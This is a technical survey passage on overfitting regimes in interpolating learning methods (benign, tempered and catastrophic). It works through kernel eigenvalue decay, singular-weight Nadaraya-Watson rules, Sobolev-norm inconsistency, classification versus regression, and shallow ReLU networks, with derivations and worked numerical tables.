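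Nobody has proved that a single kernel, the same for all n, can interpolate consistently in fixed dimension. Haas and colleagues cite a non-rigorous calculation which suggests that such a kernel might exist if its eigenvalues fall at a rate close to 1/i, the same borderline case as in linear regression. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce localised units from initial weights that do not depend on n. It is also unknown how the constants in the lower bounds for random inputs depend on d, although Haas and colleagues cite arguments that these constants shrink as d grows for particular sequences of kernels.

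## The case for grading the damage: benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The theorems on standard and spiky kernels establish only whether the excess risk tends to zero. When it doesn't, the outcomes can be very different. Suppose the true function has variance 1 across inputs and the noise variance σ² is 0.01. If an inconsistent method's excess risk tends to σ², that limit is only 1% of the function's variance, an error many users would accept. Another inconsistent method might do no better than a constant, or have an error that grows without limit. The third view is that these cases need different names.

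### Two definitions of catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the limit of their expected risk as n grows with d fixed.

| | Regression | Classification with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes risk | Bayes risk |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes risk but finite | Above the Bayes risk but below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

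1-NN is tempered, with a limiting excess risk of σ². Mallinar and colleagues argue that many real interpolating methods are also tempered, including neural networks trained until they fit every label. They compare methods by plotting each one's noise profile, which is its limiting risk as a function of the noise level.

In regression, their definition of catastrophic is very lenient. A function that matches the labels at the training inputs and is zero everywhere else has learned nothing, but its risk is finite, so it counts as tempered. Medvedev and colleagues pointed out this kind of problem. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, therefore use a definition that asks how the error changes with the noise. They consider two classes, flip each training label with probability p < 1/2, and measure the clean error, the share of new inputs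 where the prediction differs from the true label. Overfitting is then

- benign if the clean error tends to zero,
- tempered if its limit is at most φ(p), for some continuous, non-decreasing function φ with φ(0) = 0, and
- catastrophic if, for some input density and some true labelling, its limit stays above a positive constant that does not depend on p.

The same idea works for regression, with σ² in place of p.

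The two definitions give different results for narrow kernels. For the Laplace kernel on a line, a bandwidth of 0.4 times the gap between data points gave an excess risk of 0.38σ² + 0.12f². At σ² = 0.01f², this is about 0.12f², roughly 18 times the excess risk of a wide kernel. Both the narrow and wide kernels are tempered under the original definition, but keeping the bandwidth at 0.4 gaps is catastrophic under the later one, because the 0.12f² term remains when the noise disappears.

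The later definition also has a drawback, because it counts errors that noise did not cause. The narrow kernel would have the same 0.12f² error with clean labels. Under this definition, "catastrophic overfitting" can therefore mean that a method fails to learn the signal.

### How eigenvalues determine the damage

For kernels, Mallinar and colleagues estimate the damage with the risk formula that Medvedev and colleagues later used for the Gaussian kernel, in which the fit reproduces a share L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of component i. If the kernel stays the same as n grows, κ tends to zero, so the fit eventually reproduces every component of f. Only the noise matters in the limit, and the risk approaches

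σ² · n / (n − Σ L_i²) = σ² · n / Σ L_i(1 − L_i).

The two forms agree because the shares add up to n. The product L_i(1 − L_i) is close to zero when the fit reproduces a component almost fully or hardly at all. The last sum is largest, close to n, when the fit spreads thinly over very many components. How large it is depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

- With very slow decay, such as 1/(i·log² i), nearly all the weight goes to components with small shares. The sum is close to n, the risk tends to σ², and overfitting is benign.
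- With a power law, the sum grows in proportion to n. The risk tends to a fixed multiple of σ², and overfitting is tempered.
- With exponential decay, e^(-ai), the shares drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a window whose width does not depend on n. The sum stays near 1/a when a is small, so the risk is about a·n·σ² and overfitting is catastrophic.

Assuming the formula holds, Mallinar and colleagues prove that overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(-log i). They conjecture that the same is true for any decay faster than every power law.

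The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically, but in high dimensions the damage can be delayed until sample sizes are very large. Mallinar and colleagues put its eigenvalues at about exp(−i^(2/d)) for data on a d-dimensional surface, and the window argument then gives a risk of order n^(2/d)·σ². A thousandfold increase in data multiplies this risk by 1,000 for d = 2, by 4 for d = 10 and by only 1.15 for d = 100. In their simulations with pure-noise labels on spheres, the error began to diverge at larger n in higher dimensions, and on a 1,000-dimensional sphere it had not begun to diverge at a million points.

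### The tempered factor for a power law

Let λ_i = i^(-α) with α > 1. For a Sobolev space of order s, this exponent is 2s/d. The shares are L_i = 1/(1 + κi^α). For large n, integrals can replace the sums, and the substitution x = κ^(1/α)·i gives

Σ L_i ≈ κ^(-1/α)·A, with A = ∫ dx/(1 + x^α), and

Σ L_i² ≈ κ^(-1/α)·B, with B = ∫ dx/(1 + x^α)²,

where x runs from 0 to infinity. Mallinar and colleagues evaluate both integrals with trigonometric functions, find that nearly everything cancels, and suspect that a simpler derivation exists. Integration by parts supplies one:

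A = ∫ αx^α/(1 + x^α)² dx = α(A − B).

Hence B = (1 − 1/α)A, and since the shares add up to n, Σ L_i² = (1 − 1/α)n. The denominator in the risk formula is n/α, so the risk tends to ασ² and the excess risk to

(α − 1)σ².

When α = 2 and n = 1,000, the condition on the shares gives κ ≈ 0.0000025. The fit reproduces 98% of component 100, half of component 637, 29% of component 1,000 and 0.4% of component 10,000. The squared shares add up to 500, so the risk is (1,000/500)σ² = 2σ².

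For a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν (called α in the first section), the exponent is 1 + 2ν/d, and the predicted excess risk is 2νσ²/d.

| Kernel | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (ν = 1/2) | σ² | 0.33σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.01σ² |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 3σ² | σ² | 0.30σ² | 0.03σ² |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 5σ² | 1.67σ² | 0.50σ² | 0.05σ² |

The damage falls with dimension and rises with the smoothness of the kernel. This would explain why the Laplace kernel does better on high-dimensional data, and it is consistent with Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem, in which the excess error never reaches zero but shrinks like 1/d.

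The right-hand columns should be read with caution because the power law describes only the tail of the eigenvalues. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, note that for the NTK the tail begins only at an index much larger than some power of d. A real data set with 100 coordinates is unlikely to contain enough points to reach the tail.

### What is proved and what is assumed

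The risk formula comes from non-rigorous methods of statistical physics, and Mallinar and colleagues say that its assumption of Gaussian eigenfunctions should be checked for each kernel. Their simulations agree well with ασ² for α from 1 upward. Because they used Gaussian features, they tested the algebra without testing that assumption.

For the Laplace kernel on a line, the exponent is 2, so the formula predicts an excess of σ². The exact excess for a fixed bandwidth is 2σ²/3, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude but not the right constant. In simulations on spheres, Mallinar and colleagues found that the Laplace excess fell roughly like 1/d, but could not tell whether the constant was 1 or smaller.

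Later work proved parts of this argument. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) assume independent features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They prove that, with high probability, the excess risk lies between two positive constants when the eigenvalues decay as a power law, and is at least a constant times n when they decay exponentially.

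Their proof uses independence to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the order of nλ_n. Real eigenfunctions all depend on the same input x, so the smallest eigenvalue can be much smaller. In a simulation on a disk, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off, while the error of a ReLU network's NTK kept growing with n. Both kernels have power-law eigenvalues, so the rate of decay alone may not determine whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. The simulation covers only finite samples, and Cheng and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open. A small smallest eigenvalue does not fully explain the growing error, because they also saw one for the Laplace kernel on a line, where the error stayed bounded.

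Barzilai and Shamir avoid the independence assumption and get a weaker bound. For eigenvalues of order i^(-1-a), they prove that noise contributes at most about σ²n^(2a), up to logarithmic factors, and that the error in the signal vanishes if f is smooth enough. They call this "nearly tempered". On a sphere in d coordinates, a = 1/(d − 1) for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. With 21 coordinates, n^(2a) is about 2 at a thousand points and 4 at a million, so the bound is informative. With three coordinates, it equals n, so the bound does not rule out catastrophic overfitting.

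*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent and real features obey the same upper bounds if the ridge penalty is at least of order n^(-(1+a)). At exactly that order, noise contributes at most a constant times σ². On the sphere, this order is n^(-2s/d), the threshold below which Haas and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so the fit is provably tempered at the threshold. For exact interpolation on the sphere, these results give a constant lower bound but no constant upper bound.

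### Weights that depend on distance

The clearest example of all three regimes needs no kernel matrix. Barzilai and colleagues study the singular weighted vote

sign( Σ y_i / ‖x − x_i‖^β ),

with labels of −1 and +1. It interpolates for every β > 0, and the theorem of Devroye and colleagues makes it consistent at β = d. For other exponents, Barzilai and colleagues prove that it is tempered if β > d and catastrophic if β < d. They assume only that the inputs have a density that is continuous almost everywhere, and that the true label is constant in a neighbourhood of almost every point.

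For β > d, the limiting clean error lies between

C₁·p^c and C₂·p·(log(1/p))^(1/(1 − d/β)),

where c = (2^(β/d)/(β/d − 1))^(1/(β/d − 1)) and the constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on β/d.

By the same ranking argument as for β = d, the i-th nearest neighbour has a weight of about 1/i^(β/d), apart from a common factor. If β exceeds d, the sum of these weights converges, so some finite number k of neighbours outweighs all the rest, however large n is. When those k labels agree, the prediction agrees with them. An error therefore requires at least one of the k labels to be flipped, which has probability at most kp. An error is certain if all k are flipped, which has probability p^k. The logarithm appears because distances are random, so k has to grow slowly as p falls to keep unusual arrangements of points rarer than flips.

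### The case β = 2d

At β = 2d, the weights are about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The nearest neighbour has 61% of the total, the next has 15%, and all the others together have 24%. More data does not change these proportions, as it does at β = d.

If the weights followed this pattern exactly, the nearest label would always determine the prediction, and the rule would be 1-NN. With random distances, the nearest neighbour has more weight than all the others combined at 2/π, or 64%, of queries. At those queries, flipping the nearest neighbour's label causes an error whatever the other labels are, so the clean error is at least 0.64p.

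The theorem's bounds are much looser. At β = 2d, they are of order p⁴ and p·log²(1/p). For p = 0.01, these are 0.00000001 and 0.21, ignoring constant factors.

The reduction to ranked neighbours in fact leads to an exact answer, which Barzilai and colleagues do not state. Near a query, the correctly labelled and the flipped points form two independent random patterns, with densities in the ratio (1 − p) to p. Their total weights are (1 − p)^(β/d)·S and p^(β/d)·S′, where S and S′ are independent and have the same distribution. At β = 2d, each is a constant multiple of 1/Z² for a standard normal Z. The vote goes wrong when the ratio of two independent normal variables exceeds (1 − p)/p in absolute value. Since that ratio has a Cauchy distribution, the limiting clean error is

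(2/π)·arctan(p/(1 − p)).

For general β > d, write ρ = d/β. The known distribution of S/S′ gives

(1/(πρ)) · arctan( sin(πρ) / ((1 − p)/p + cos(πρ)) ),

which is about p·sin(πρ)/(πρ) when p is small.

| Exponent β | Clean error, p = 1% | Clean error, p = 10% | Clean error, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1d | 0.10% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 1.5d | 0.42% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 2d | 0.64% | 7.0% | 26% |
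| 3d | 0.83% | 8.7% | 28% |
| Very large (1-NN) | 1% | 10% | 30% |

So for every fixed β > d, the error is proportional to p when p is small. The theorem's upper bound has the right order apart from the logarithm, but its lower bound is far too small.

### Exponents below the dimension

When β < d, distant points dominate. The average of y_i/‖x − x_i‖^β over the data then converges to (1 − 2p) times its value for clean labels. The factor 1 − 2p is positive for every p below one half, so the sign of the limit, and therefore the limiting prediction, is the same for all such p.

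Barzilai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by placing a small share of the inputs in a ball with true label −1 and the rest in a surrounding shell with true label +1. If the ball's share is small enough, the shell's points have more total weight than the ball's, even at the ball's centre. Their one-dimensional experiment has the same structure, with 10% of the inputs between 0 and 1/4 and 90% between 3/4 and 1. With β = 1/2 and a query at 1/8, the average weight of a point is 5.66 in the left interval and 1.16 in the right one. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.57 for the left interval and 1.04 for the right, so the prediction is the right interval's label. The same happens throughout the left interval, and the clean error tends to 10% at every noise level. In simulations with 2,000 points, the error rose quickly to about 10% as β fell below 1, whatever the value of p.

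This result describes a worst case. At β = 0.9, the rule classifies the same left interval correctly for large n, and only a smaller group would be outvoted. If the true label is the same everywhere, the rule is correct in the limit for any β < d. The damage comes from smoothing over too large an area and would occur even with clean labels.

### What this means for dimension and shape

The formula for β > d depends on β and d only through their ratio. At β = 2d, the rule has a clean error of about 0.64p whether d is 1 or 1,000. Fixing the dimension therefore does not determine how much harm interpolation does. Depending on β, the same rule in the same dimension can have no limiting error, an error below p, or an error unrelated to p. Dimension does seem to matter for the Laplace kernel, through the factor 1/d, but that dependence is a property of the kernel.

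With this rule, benign overfitting occurs only at β = d, so a singular weight at each data point isn't enough for consistency. Barzilai and colleagues call this a "delicate sliver", though the table makes it look less delicate. At β = 1.1d, the rule lets through only about a tenth of a small noise level, and at β = d the noise error shrinks so slowly that a slightly larger exponent makes little difference at a million points. Only rules that use all the data need such exact tuning, while the truncated rule of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov is consistent for a whole range of exponents.

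When the dimension of the data is unknown, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. In a second experiment, Barzilai and colleagues placed the inputs on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space. The best exponent β was 2, the dimension of the surface. By the formula, with 4% of labels flipped, β = 3 gives a limiting clean error of 1.8%. With β = 1, the rule would misclassify an entire cap containing a tenth of the inputs.

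### When the noise is large

The argument for accepting tempered overfitting depends on low noise. With 30% of labels flipped, the vote with β = 2d gets 26% of the true labels wrong, while a consistent method would eventually get none wrong. In regression, the formula gives an excess of 5σ² for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 on a line, so predicting the mean everywhere would be better once σ² exceeds a fifth of the variance of f. Both this excess and one of 0.01σ² count as "tempered".

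Low noise also doesn't improve how interpolation compares with tuned ridge regression. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) defines the cost of overfitting as the interpolant's test error divided by the test error with the best ridge penalty. Like the work of Mallinar and colleagues, the paper relies on the Gaussian assumption, but its ratio applies at any sample size and for any target function. For a power law and large n, the formula of Mallinar and colleagues makes this ratio α at every noise level, because the test error approaches σ² for well-tuned ridge regression and ασ² for the interpolant. With α = 2, interpolation doubles the test error whether σ² is 0.0001 or 1. The extra error may be too small to matter when σ² is 0.0001, but in both cases a ridge penalty would remove it and more data would not.

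## Which measure of error makes interpolation harmless

The terms benign, tempered and catastrophic describe error averaged over random test inputs, as do the consistency theorems for singular weights, spiky kernels and growing dimension. This average gives little weight to the small neighbourhoods in which an interpolant follows the noise. Some uses of a predictor depend on its error in those neighbourhoods, while others require something weaker than a small mean squared error.

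### The largest error

At a training input, an interpolant's error is the noise ε_i in that label. Its largest error over all inputs is therefore at least the largest |ε_i|, so no interpolant of noisy labels can converge to f uniformly, whatever the dimension. With noise of ±σ, the largest error never falls below σ. With Gaussian noise, it grows with the number of labels, because the largest noise value is typically about 3.4σ among a thousand labels and 5σ among a million. If the fit is continuous, excluding the training inputs doesn't help, because the error is almost as large in a small ball around each of them.

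The largest error matters when someone searches for inputs instead of drawing them at random. For example, an engineer might use a fitted function to find the design with the highest predicted strength. An interpolant's maximum is at least as high as the highest noisy label, so the search tends to end on a spike, even if the excess risk is close to zero.

### Misclassified points near every input

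For classification, Belkin and colleagues proved that wrong predictions can be extremely rare and still lie arbitrarily close to every input. They assume that the inputs have a positive density on a bounded, closed region and that both labels are possible at every input. Let A_n be the set of inputs where an interpolating classifier trained on n examples disagrees with the best classifier. If the method is consistent, the probability that a new input falls in A_n tends to zero as n grows. But for any distance r > 0, the probability over training samples that every input is within r of a point in A_n tends to one.

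The proof covers the region with finitely many small cells. Each new training point has a positive probability of landing in a given cell with the wrong label, so every cell eventually contains a mislabelled point. An interpolating classifier reproduces the wrong label at each of these points.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a unit square divided into cells with sides of 0.01, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With two million data points, each of the 10,000 cells contains 20 mislabelled points on average. The probability that a given cell has none is about e^(-20), so the probability that any cell has none is at most about 0.00002. If every cell has at least one, every input is within 0.015 of a misclassified point.

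This part of the argument applies to every interpolating classifier, including 1-NN. Consistency makes the misclassified regions small but does not remove them. For example, under the truncated singular-weight rule on a line, with a million points and a = 0.4, one label outweighs the others only within about 10^(-12) of its input.

Belkin and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism for adversarial examples, inputs that a neural network misclassifies after a tiny, deliberate change. It fits the observation that random changes rarely cause such errors, while a targeted search finds them easily. They conjecture that the weakness may be common to interpolating methods, and note that some non-interpolating local rules resist certain attacks.

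The theorem does not show that mislabelled training points cause adversarial examples in real networks. It assumes label noise, which is rare in standard image collections, and enough data to put mislabelled points close to every input, which is unrealistic in high dimension. For 100,000 mislabelled points in 784 dimensions, the spacing n^(-1/d) is 0.985. Real images vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but the nearest mislabelled image is normally still a visibly different picture. If mislabelled points were the main cause, adversarial examples should cluster around them and become much rarer once the labels are corrected.

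### One input as data accumulates

A user may also follow the prediction at a single input x as new data arrive. Mitra and Sire prove in *AI without networks* (2021) that the expected squared error at x of the Hilbert estimate, which uses weights 1/r^d, goes to zero like σ²/ln n. But Devroye and colleagues showed that the estimate cannot converge strongly, meaning with probability 1 as a single data set grows. According to Belkin and colleagues, it almost surely fails to converge at any fixed input, even when f is constant.

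A rough count reconciles the two results. Given the size of this rule's spikes, the n-th data point outweighs all earlier ones at x with probability about 1/(n ln n). These probabilities add up to infinity, but very slowly. The expected number of such points is ln 2, or about 0.7, between a thousand and a million data points, and the same again between a million and 10^12. Each one pulls the prediction at x towards a single noisy label. At any given large n, a recent disturbance is unlikely, so the average error is small, but disturbances keep occurring as n grows.

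Belkin and colleagues expected their interpolating rules to behave similarly. The triangulation rule clearly does, because its noise never averages out. The same count suggests that truncated singular weights behave differently. On a line with a = 0.4 and k = n^(2/3), a new point dominates the prediction at x with probability of order 1/n². Ignoring constants, the expected number of such points after the first thousand is 0.001. The prediction at any fixed x therefore eventually stops jumping, even though misclassified points remain close to x at every sample size.

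### Errors in slopes

Some users need the rate of change of f, for example to get velocities from measured positions. Suppose the labels are 1,000 evenly spaced measurements on an interval of length 1, with σ = 0.1. If we join neighbouring labels with straight lines, noise causes an error of about √2·σ·n, or 141, in the slope of each line. With a million measurements, the error is about 141,000. The mean squared error of the fitted values is 2σ²/3 in both cases.

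*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* proves a general result of this kind for minimum-norm interpolation. Write the error as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions with coefficients g_i. The paper measures it by

Σ λ_i^(-u/s) g_i², with 0 ≤ u < s,

where λ_i are the eigenvalues and s is the kernel's Sobolev order. At u = 0, this is the mean squared error. For u > 0, it also penalises rapid variation, and is equivalent to a squared Sobolev norm of order u. The order can be a fraction, so u = 0.1 amounts to a tenth of a derivative.

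For Sobolev kernels, the main assumptions are:

- The inputs come from a bounded region with a smooth boundary, and their density lies between two positive constants.
- The noise variance is at least σ² everywhere.
- The regression function f has a finite norm of order u.
- The kernel stays the same as n grows, with s > d/2.

For every ε > 0 and large enough n, the error averaged over the noise is then at least a constant times

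σ²·n^(2u/d − ε),

with high probability over the inputs. For any u > 0, however small, it tends to infinity. At u = 0, the bound is only the n^(-ε) that Li and colleagues had found, though under weaker conditions on the kernel.

The exponent is consistent with the spacing between data points, which is about n^(-1/d). A bump of height σ and about that width has squared derivatives of order u that average about σ²·n^(2u/d). The result holds in every fixed dimension, but the bound grows more slowly when d is large. For u = 1/2, a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the bound, ignoring the ε, by 1,000 on a line, by 10 in three dimensions and by 1.07 in 100 dimensions. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty attains the best possible rates in the same norms, so the failure comes from interpolating.

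Because the kernel is fixed, the theorem doesn't cover spiky kernels, whose spikes narrow as n grows. For interpolants in general, the dividing line is u = d/2. Above it, a Sobolev norm bounds the largest value of a function, so convergence would have to be uniform, which noisy labels rule out. Below it, sufficiently thin spikes can be harmless. By the usual rough calculation, n spikes of width w contribute about

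σ²·n·w^(d−2u).

In three dimensions with n = 1,000 and u = 1, spikes half as wide as the spacing contribute 50σ², whereas spikes of width 0.0001 contribute 0.1σ². An interpolant can therefore have accurate slopes on average in three dimensions but not on a line. This is one way a higher dimension helps even when the spikes can have any shape.

### Right in sign, wrong in value

Classification is easier than regression because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. As Wang and Scott recall, if a regression estimate is consistent, so is the classifier that takes its sign. With labels 0 and 1, let η be the probability of label 1 at x, and η̂ its estimate. The classifier makes a wrong decision at x only if η̂ and η are on opposite sides of 1/2. That decision raises the error probability by |2η − 1|, which is then at most 2|η̂ − η|. The resulting bounds on risk can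 be loose. For the Hilbert estimate with 10% wrong labels and a million points, Mitra and Sire's bound on the excess classification risk is about 16 percentage points, twice the actual excess of 1-NN.

The reverse implication fails. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang et al., 2020) studies linear interpolation with Gaussian features of two different variances. The earlier example is a simple case: one signal feature has variance 1, and N other features have a small variance v and together act as an implicit ridge penalty of Nv.

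Scale the signal to have variance 1. Let S be the share of the true coefficient that the fit keeps, and C the standard deviation of everything the other features add at a new input. The fit is then S·U + C·V, where U and V are independent standard normal variables and U is the true signal. The two errors are

(1 − S)² + C² for regression, and (1/π)·arctan(C/S) for classification.

The second formula holds because the sign is wrong when V/U < −S/C, and V/U has a Cauchy distribution. Regression needs S close to 1 and C close to 0, but classification only needs C to be small compared with S.

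The table applies these formulas with n = 100 and the approximation K ≈ K_signal + Nv·I. The squared error is for a fit to noiseless real-valued labels, divided by the null predictor's squared error. The classification error is how often the predicted sign differs from the true sign, for a fit to the signs of those labels with 10% flipped.

| Small features N | Variance v | Signal kept in regression | Squared error | Classification error |
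|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 9% | 0.83 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.83 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 48% |

The second and third rows have the same hidden penalty and nearly the same squared error. The second row has a hundred times as many small features, which spread the unwanted part of the fit more thinly, so the signs of its predictions are far more accurate.

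As n grows, Muthukumar and colleagues find three regimes, which in this example are:

- If Nv is much smaller than n, both errors tend to zero.
- If Nv lies well between n and √(nN), the squared error tends to that of the null predictor while the classification error tends to zero.
- If Nv is much larger than √(nN), the squared error is again that of the null predictor and classification is no better than guessing.

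Flipping a fixed share of the labels doesn't change these limits, as long as the share is less than half. Dimension still matters, because N has to grow faster than n. The proof relies on Gaussian features, and Muthukumar and colleagues say their results do not extend to kernels.

In the middle regime, the large squared error comes from the shrunken signal, not from noise. Multiplying the second row's regression fit by 11 would reduce its squared error from 0.83 to about 0.01, though the result would no longer interpolate. Classification doesn't depend on the scale of the fit, so it doesn't need this correction.

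Classification does need a small squared error when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 20%. With labels of −1 and +1, this means treating whenever the predicted average label is above −0.6. Nearly all outputs of the second row's classifier lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so a doctor using it would treat practically everyone, although 95% of its signs are right. Any use of predicted probabilities also needs a small squared error.

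### When no linear function is correct

In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2023) found another difference between regression and classification. Each input in the paper's model consists of a few coordinates x, which can have any distribution, and a long vector z that is nearly orthogonal to the z of every other data point. A residual e at one data point can be fitted using that point's own z, which adds e²/‖z‖² to the squared norm. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore amounts to weighted least squares on x, with weights 1/‖z‖².

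Any such weights lead to the right coefficients if the regression function is linear in x, but they can lead to the wrong ones if it isn't. In Shamir's example, x is a single number, uniform on an interval around zero, y = e^x with no random noise, and ‖z‖² is close to y. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of 1.10 and a mean squared error of 1.41. The interpolant's coefficient tends to zero and its error to 1.81, the same as always predicting zero.

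Changing the training loss would not solve the problem. An interpolant has zero training error under squared loss, absolute loss and any other loss that is zero only for an exact fit, so minimising any of them can lead to the same function. But the best prediction is the mean label under squared loss and the median under absolute loss. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. The interpolant's prediction tends to the mean, 2, which has an expected absolute error of 1.8. Predicting the median, 1, would reduce that error to 1.

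For classification, Shamir studied the max-margin predictor, the smallest coefficient vector for which every training label times its prediction is at least 1. In the limit, its coefficients on x minimise the average of

max(0, 1 − y·(x·v))² / ‖z‖²

over coefficient vectors v. This loss penalises wrong signs and narrow margins but not predictions that are far on the correct side. Suppose a linear function of x separates the true classes with a margin, and random flips then corrupt the labels. For bounded x, under mild further conditions, there is always some positive noise level below which the predictor's error tends to the Bayes risk. If each class is also symmetric around a point on a common line through the origin, this holds for every noise level below one half.

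Shamir also gives a counterexample in which the max-margin predictor fails, so interpolation is not always harmless in classification. The positive results also assume very high dimension. When z is Gaussian, the sufficient condition is that n³·(log d)/d tends to zero. For n = 100, that expression drops below 1 only when d exceeds about 17 million, although Shamir did not try to find the weakest condition.

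## Trained neural networks and real data

A kernel fixes the similarity between any two inputs before training starts. In an ordinary neural network, the hidden weights change during training, so the similarities change too. Theorems about kernels therefore apply to networks only under extra conditions. Real inputs such as photographs and recordings also do not spread evenly over a ball or a sphere, as the theorems' idealized inputs do.

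### Very wide networks

Haas and colleagues applied their general inconsistency theorem to two kernels that describe infinitely wide ReLU networks. The NTK applies when training updates every layer. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel applies when it updates only the last one. The inputs lie on part of a sphere whose surface has dimension d, so they have d + 1 coordinates. Theorem 4 states that overfitting is inconsistent for

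- the NTK of a fully connected network of any fixed depth from 2 upwards, with biases that start at zero, if d ≥ 2, and
- the NNGP kernel of a network without biases, of any fixed depth from 3 upwards, if d ≥ 6.

As in the general theorem, "overfitting" includes training that stops late.

The depth condition arises because a two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent only an even function plus a linear one, which follows from max(0, z) = (|z| + z)/2. Its NNGP kernel therefore does not generate a full Sobolev space. Adding a third layer removes the restriction.

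The conditions on d come from requiring the Sobolev order to be below 3d/4. The NTK has order (d+1)/2, like the Laplace kernel, and the NNGP kernel has order (d+3)/2. The NTK's order equals 3d/4 at d = 2, and the NNGP kernel's does at d = 6, so each stated range appears to include one dimension too many. Haas and colleagues' theorem for the whole sphere covers these two cases, but only for the expected excess risk.

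Extending the kernel results to neural networks requires the networks to be very wide. Each weight then moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and the similarities between inputs stay as they were at the start. The width also has to grow with the number of training points n, because a network of fixed size could not fit arbitrarily many noisy labels. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates let the hidden features change even at infinite width, but Haas and colleagues leave these alternatives to future work.

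Interpolating ReLU networks can be consistent. Park and colleagues recount that Mücke and Steinwart constructed such networks with two hidden layers by adding local corrections to a regression estimate. Park and colleagues' own networks with localized initial weights are another example. Many networks fit the labels, and consistency depends on which one the training method selects.

### Tall spikes on a line

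With a single input coordinate, theory can go beyond the kernel regime. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied two-layer networks of unlimited width that fit every label with the smallest sum of squared weights. (A linear term may be added at no cost.) The resulting function minimises

∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx

over all interpolating functions. This is the total amount of bending, with slightly more weight far from zero, and it does not correspond to the norm of any kernel.

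The fit is piecewise linear, but it does not always join neighbouring labels with a straight line. For example, four neighbouring inputs might have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, with the fit bending upwards at the outer two. Joining the inner labels with a straight line requires a downward bend at each inner point. Extending the two outer lines until they meet replaces these with a single bend of the same total size, at a weighted average of their positions. Because √(1 + x²) is convex, the single bend has a smaller penalty, so the fit rises above both inner labels. It peaks at 1.5 when the gaps are equal and at 6 when the outer gaps are a tenth as wide as the middle one.

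Random inputs always include some unusually small gaps. The probability that both outer gaps are below a small fraction t of the typical spacing is proportional to t², and the peak is then at least of order 1/t. The average of |error|^p is therefore finite only if the integral of t^(-p)·t converges near zero, which requires p < 2. Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered with high probability for 1 ≤ p < 2, which includes absolute error (p = 1), with a bound proportional to 1/(2 − p). They also prove that it is catastrophic with Gaussian noise for p ≥ 2, which includes squared error (p = 2).

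Overfitting at p = 2 is catastrophic, but by the same count the mean squared error grows only like log n, so it roughly doubles between a thousand and a million points. If the labels are bounded, unbounded growth is also easy to prevent by clipping the fit to the range of the training labels, which removes the tall peaks and still fits every one of them.

Evenly spaced inputs have no close pairs, and the fit to them is tempered for every p. Joining the labels with straight lines gives a tempered fit for random inputs too, with an excess risk of 2σ²/3. So two piecewise linear interpolants of the same one-dimensional data can fall into different classes.

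Averaging over training sets changes the classification again. To the left of the first data point, the fit extends the line through the first two points, which may be arbitrarily close together, so the expected error is infinite even for p = 1. Under the original definition of Mallinar and colleagues, which uses expected risk, this fit would therefore be catastrophic for absolute error as well.

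### From one dimension to very many

In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so peak height does not matter. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir analyse the simplest such problem, where the true label is +1 everywhere and each training label is −1 with probability p. They train a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss. Once the network fits every label, gradient flow moves its weights towards the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, but it need not be a minimum.

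In one dimension, the clean error at any KKT point lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p for large n. The lower bound comes from counting runs of five consecutive flipped labels, because the fit must be negative somewhere within each run. If the KKT point is also a local minimum, the error is proportional to p. Near an isolated flipped label, the fit then rises linearly from −1 at that point to +1 at the next data point, so it crosses zero halfway between them, as in the nearest-neighbour rule.

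For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d coordinates, the clean error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

d ≥ C·n²·log(n/ε)·log(n/δ),

p is below a constant, n is at least of order log(1/δ)/p, and the weights are not much larger than the smallest possible. In such high dimension, the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Fitting each of the (1 − p)n positive labels separately would take a squared weight norm of order n. It is cheaper to make the output positive everywhere with the bias terms and fit only the pn flipped labels separately. A new input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs, so its prediction comes from the biases and is correct.

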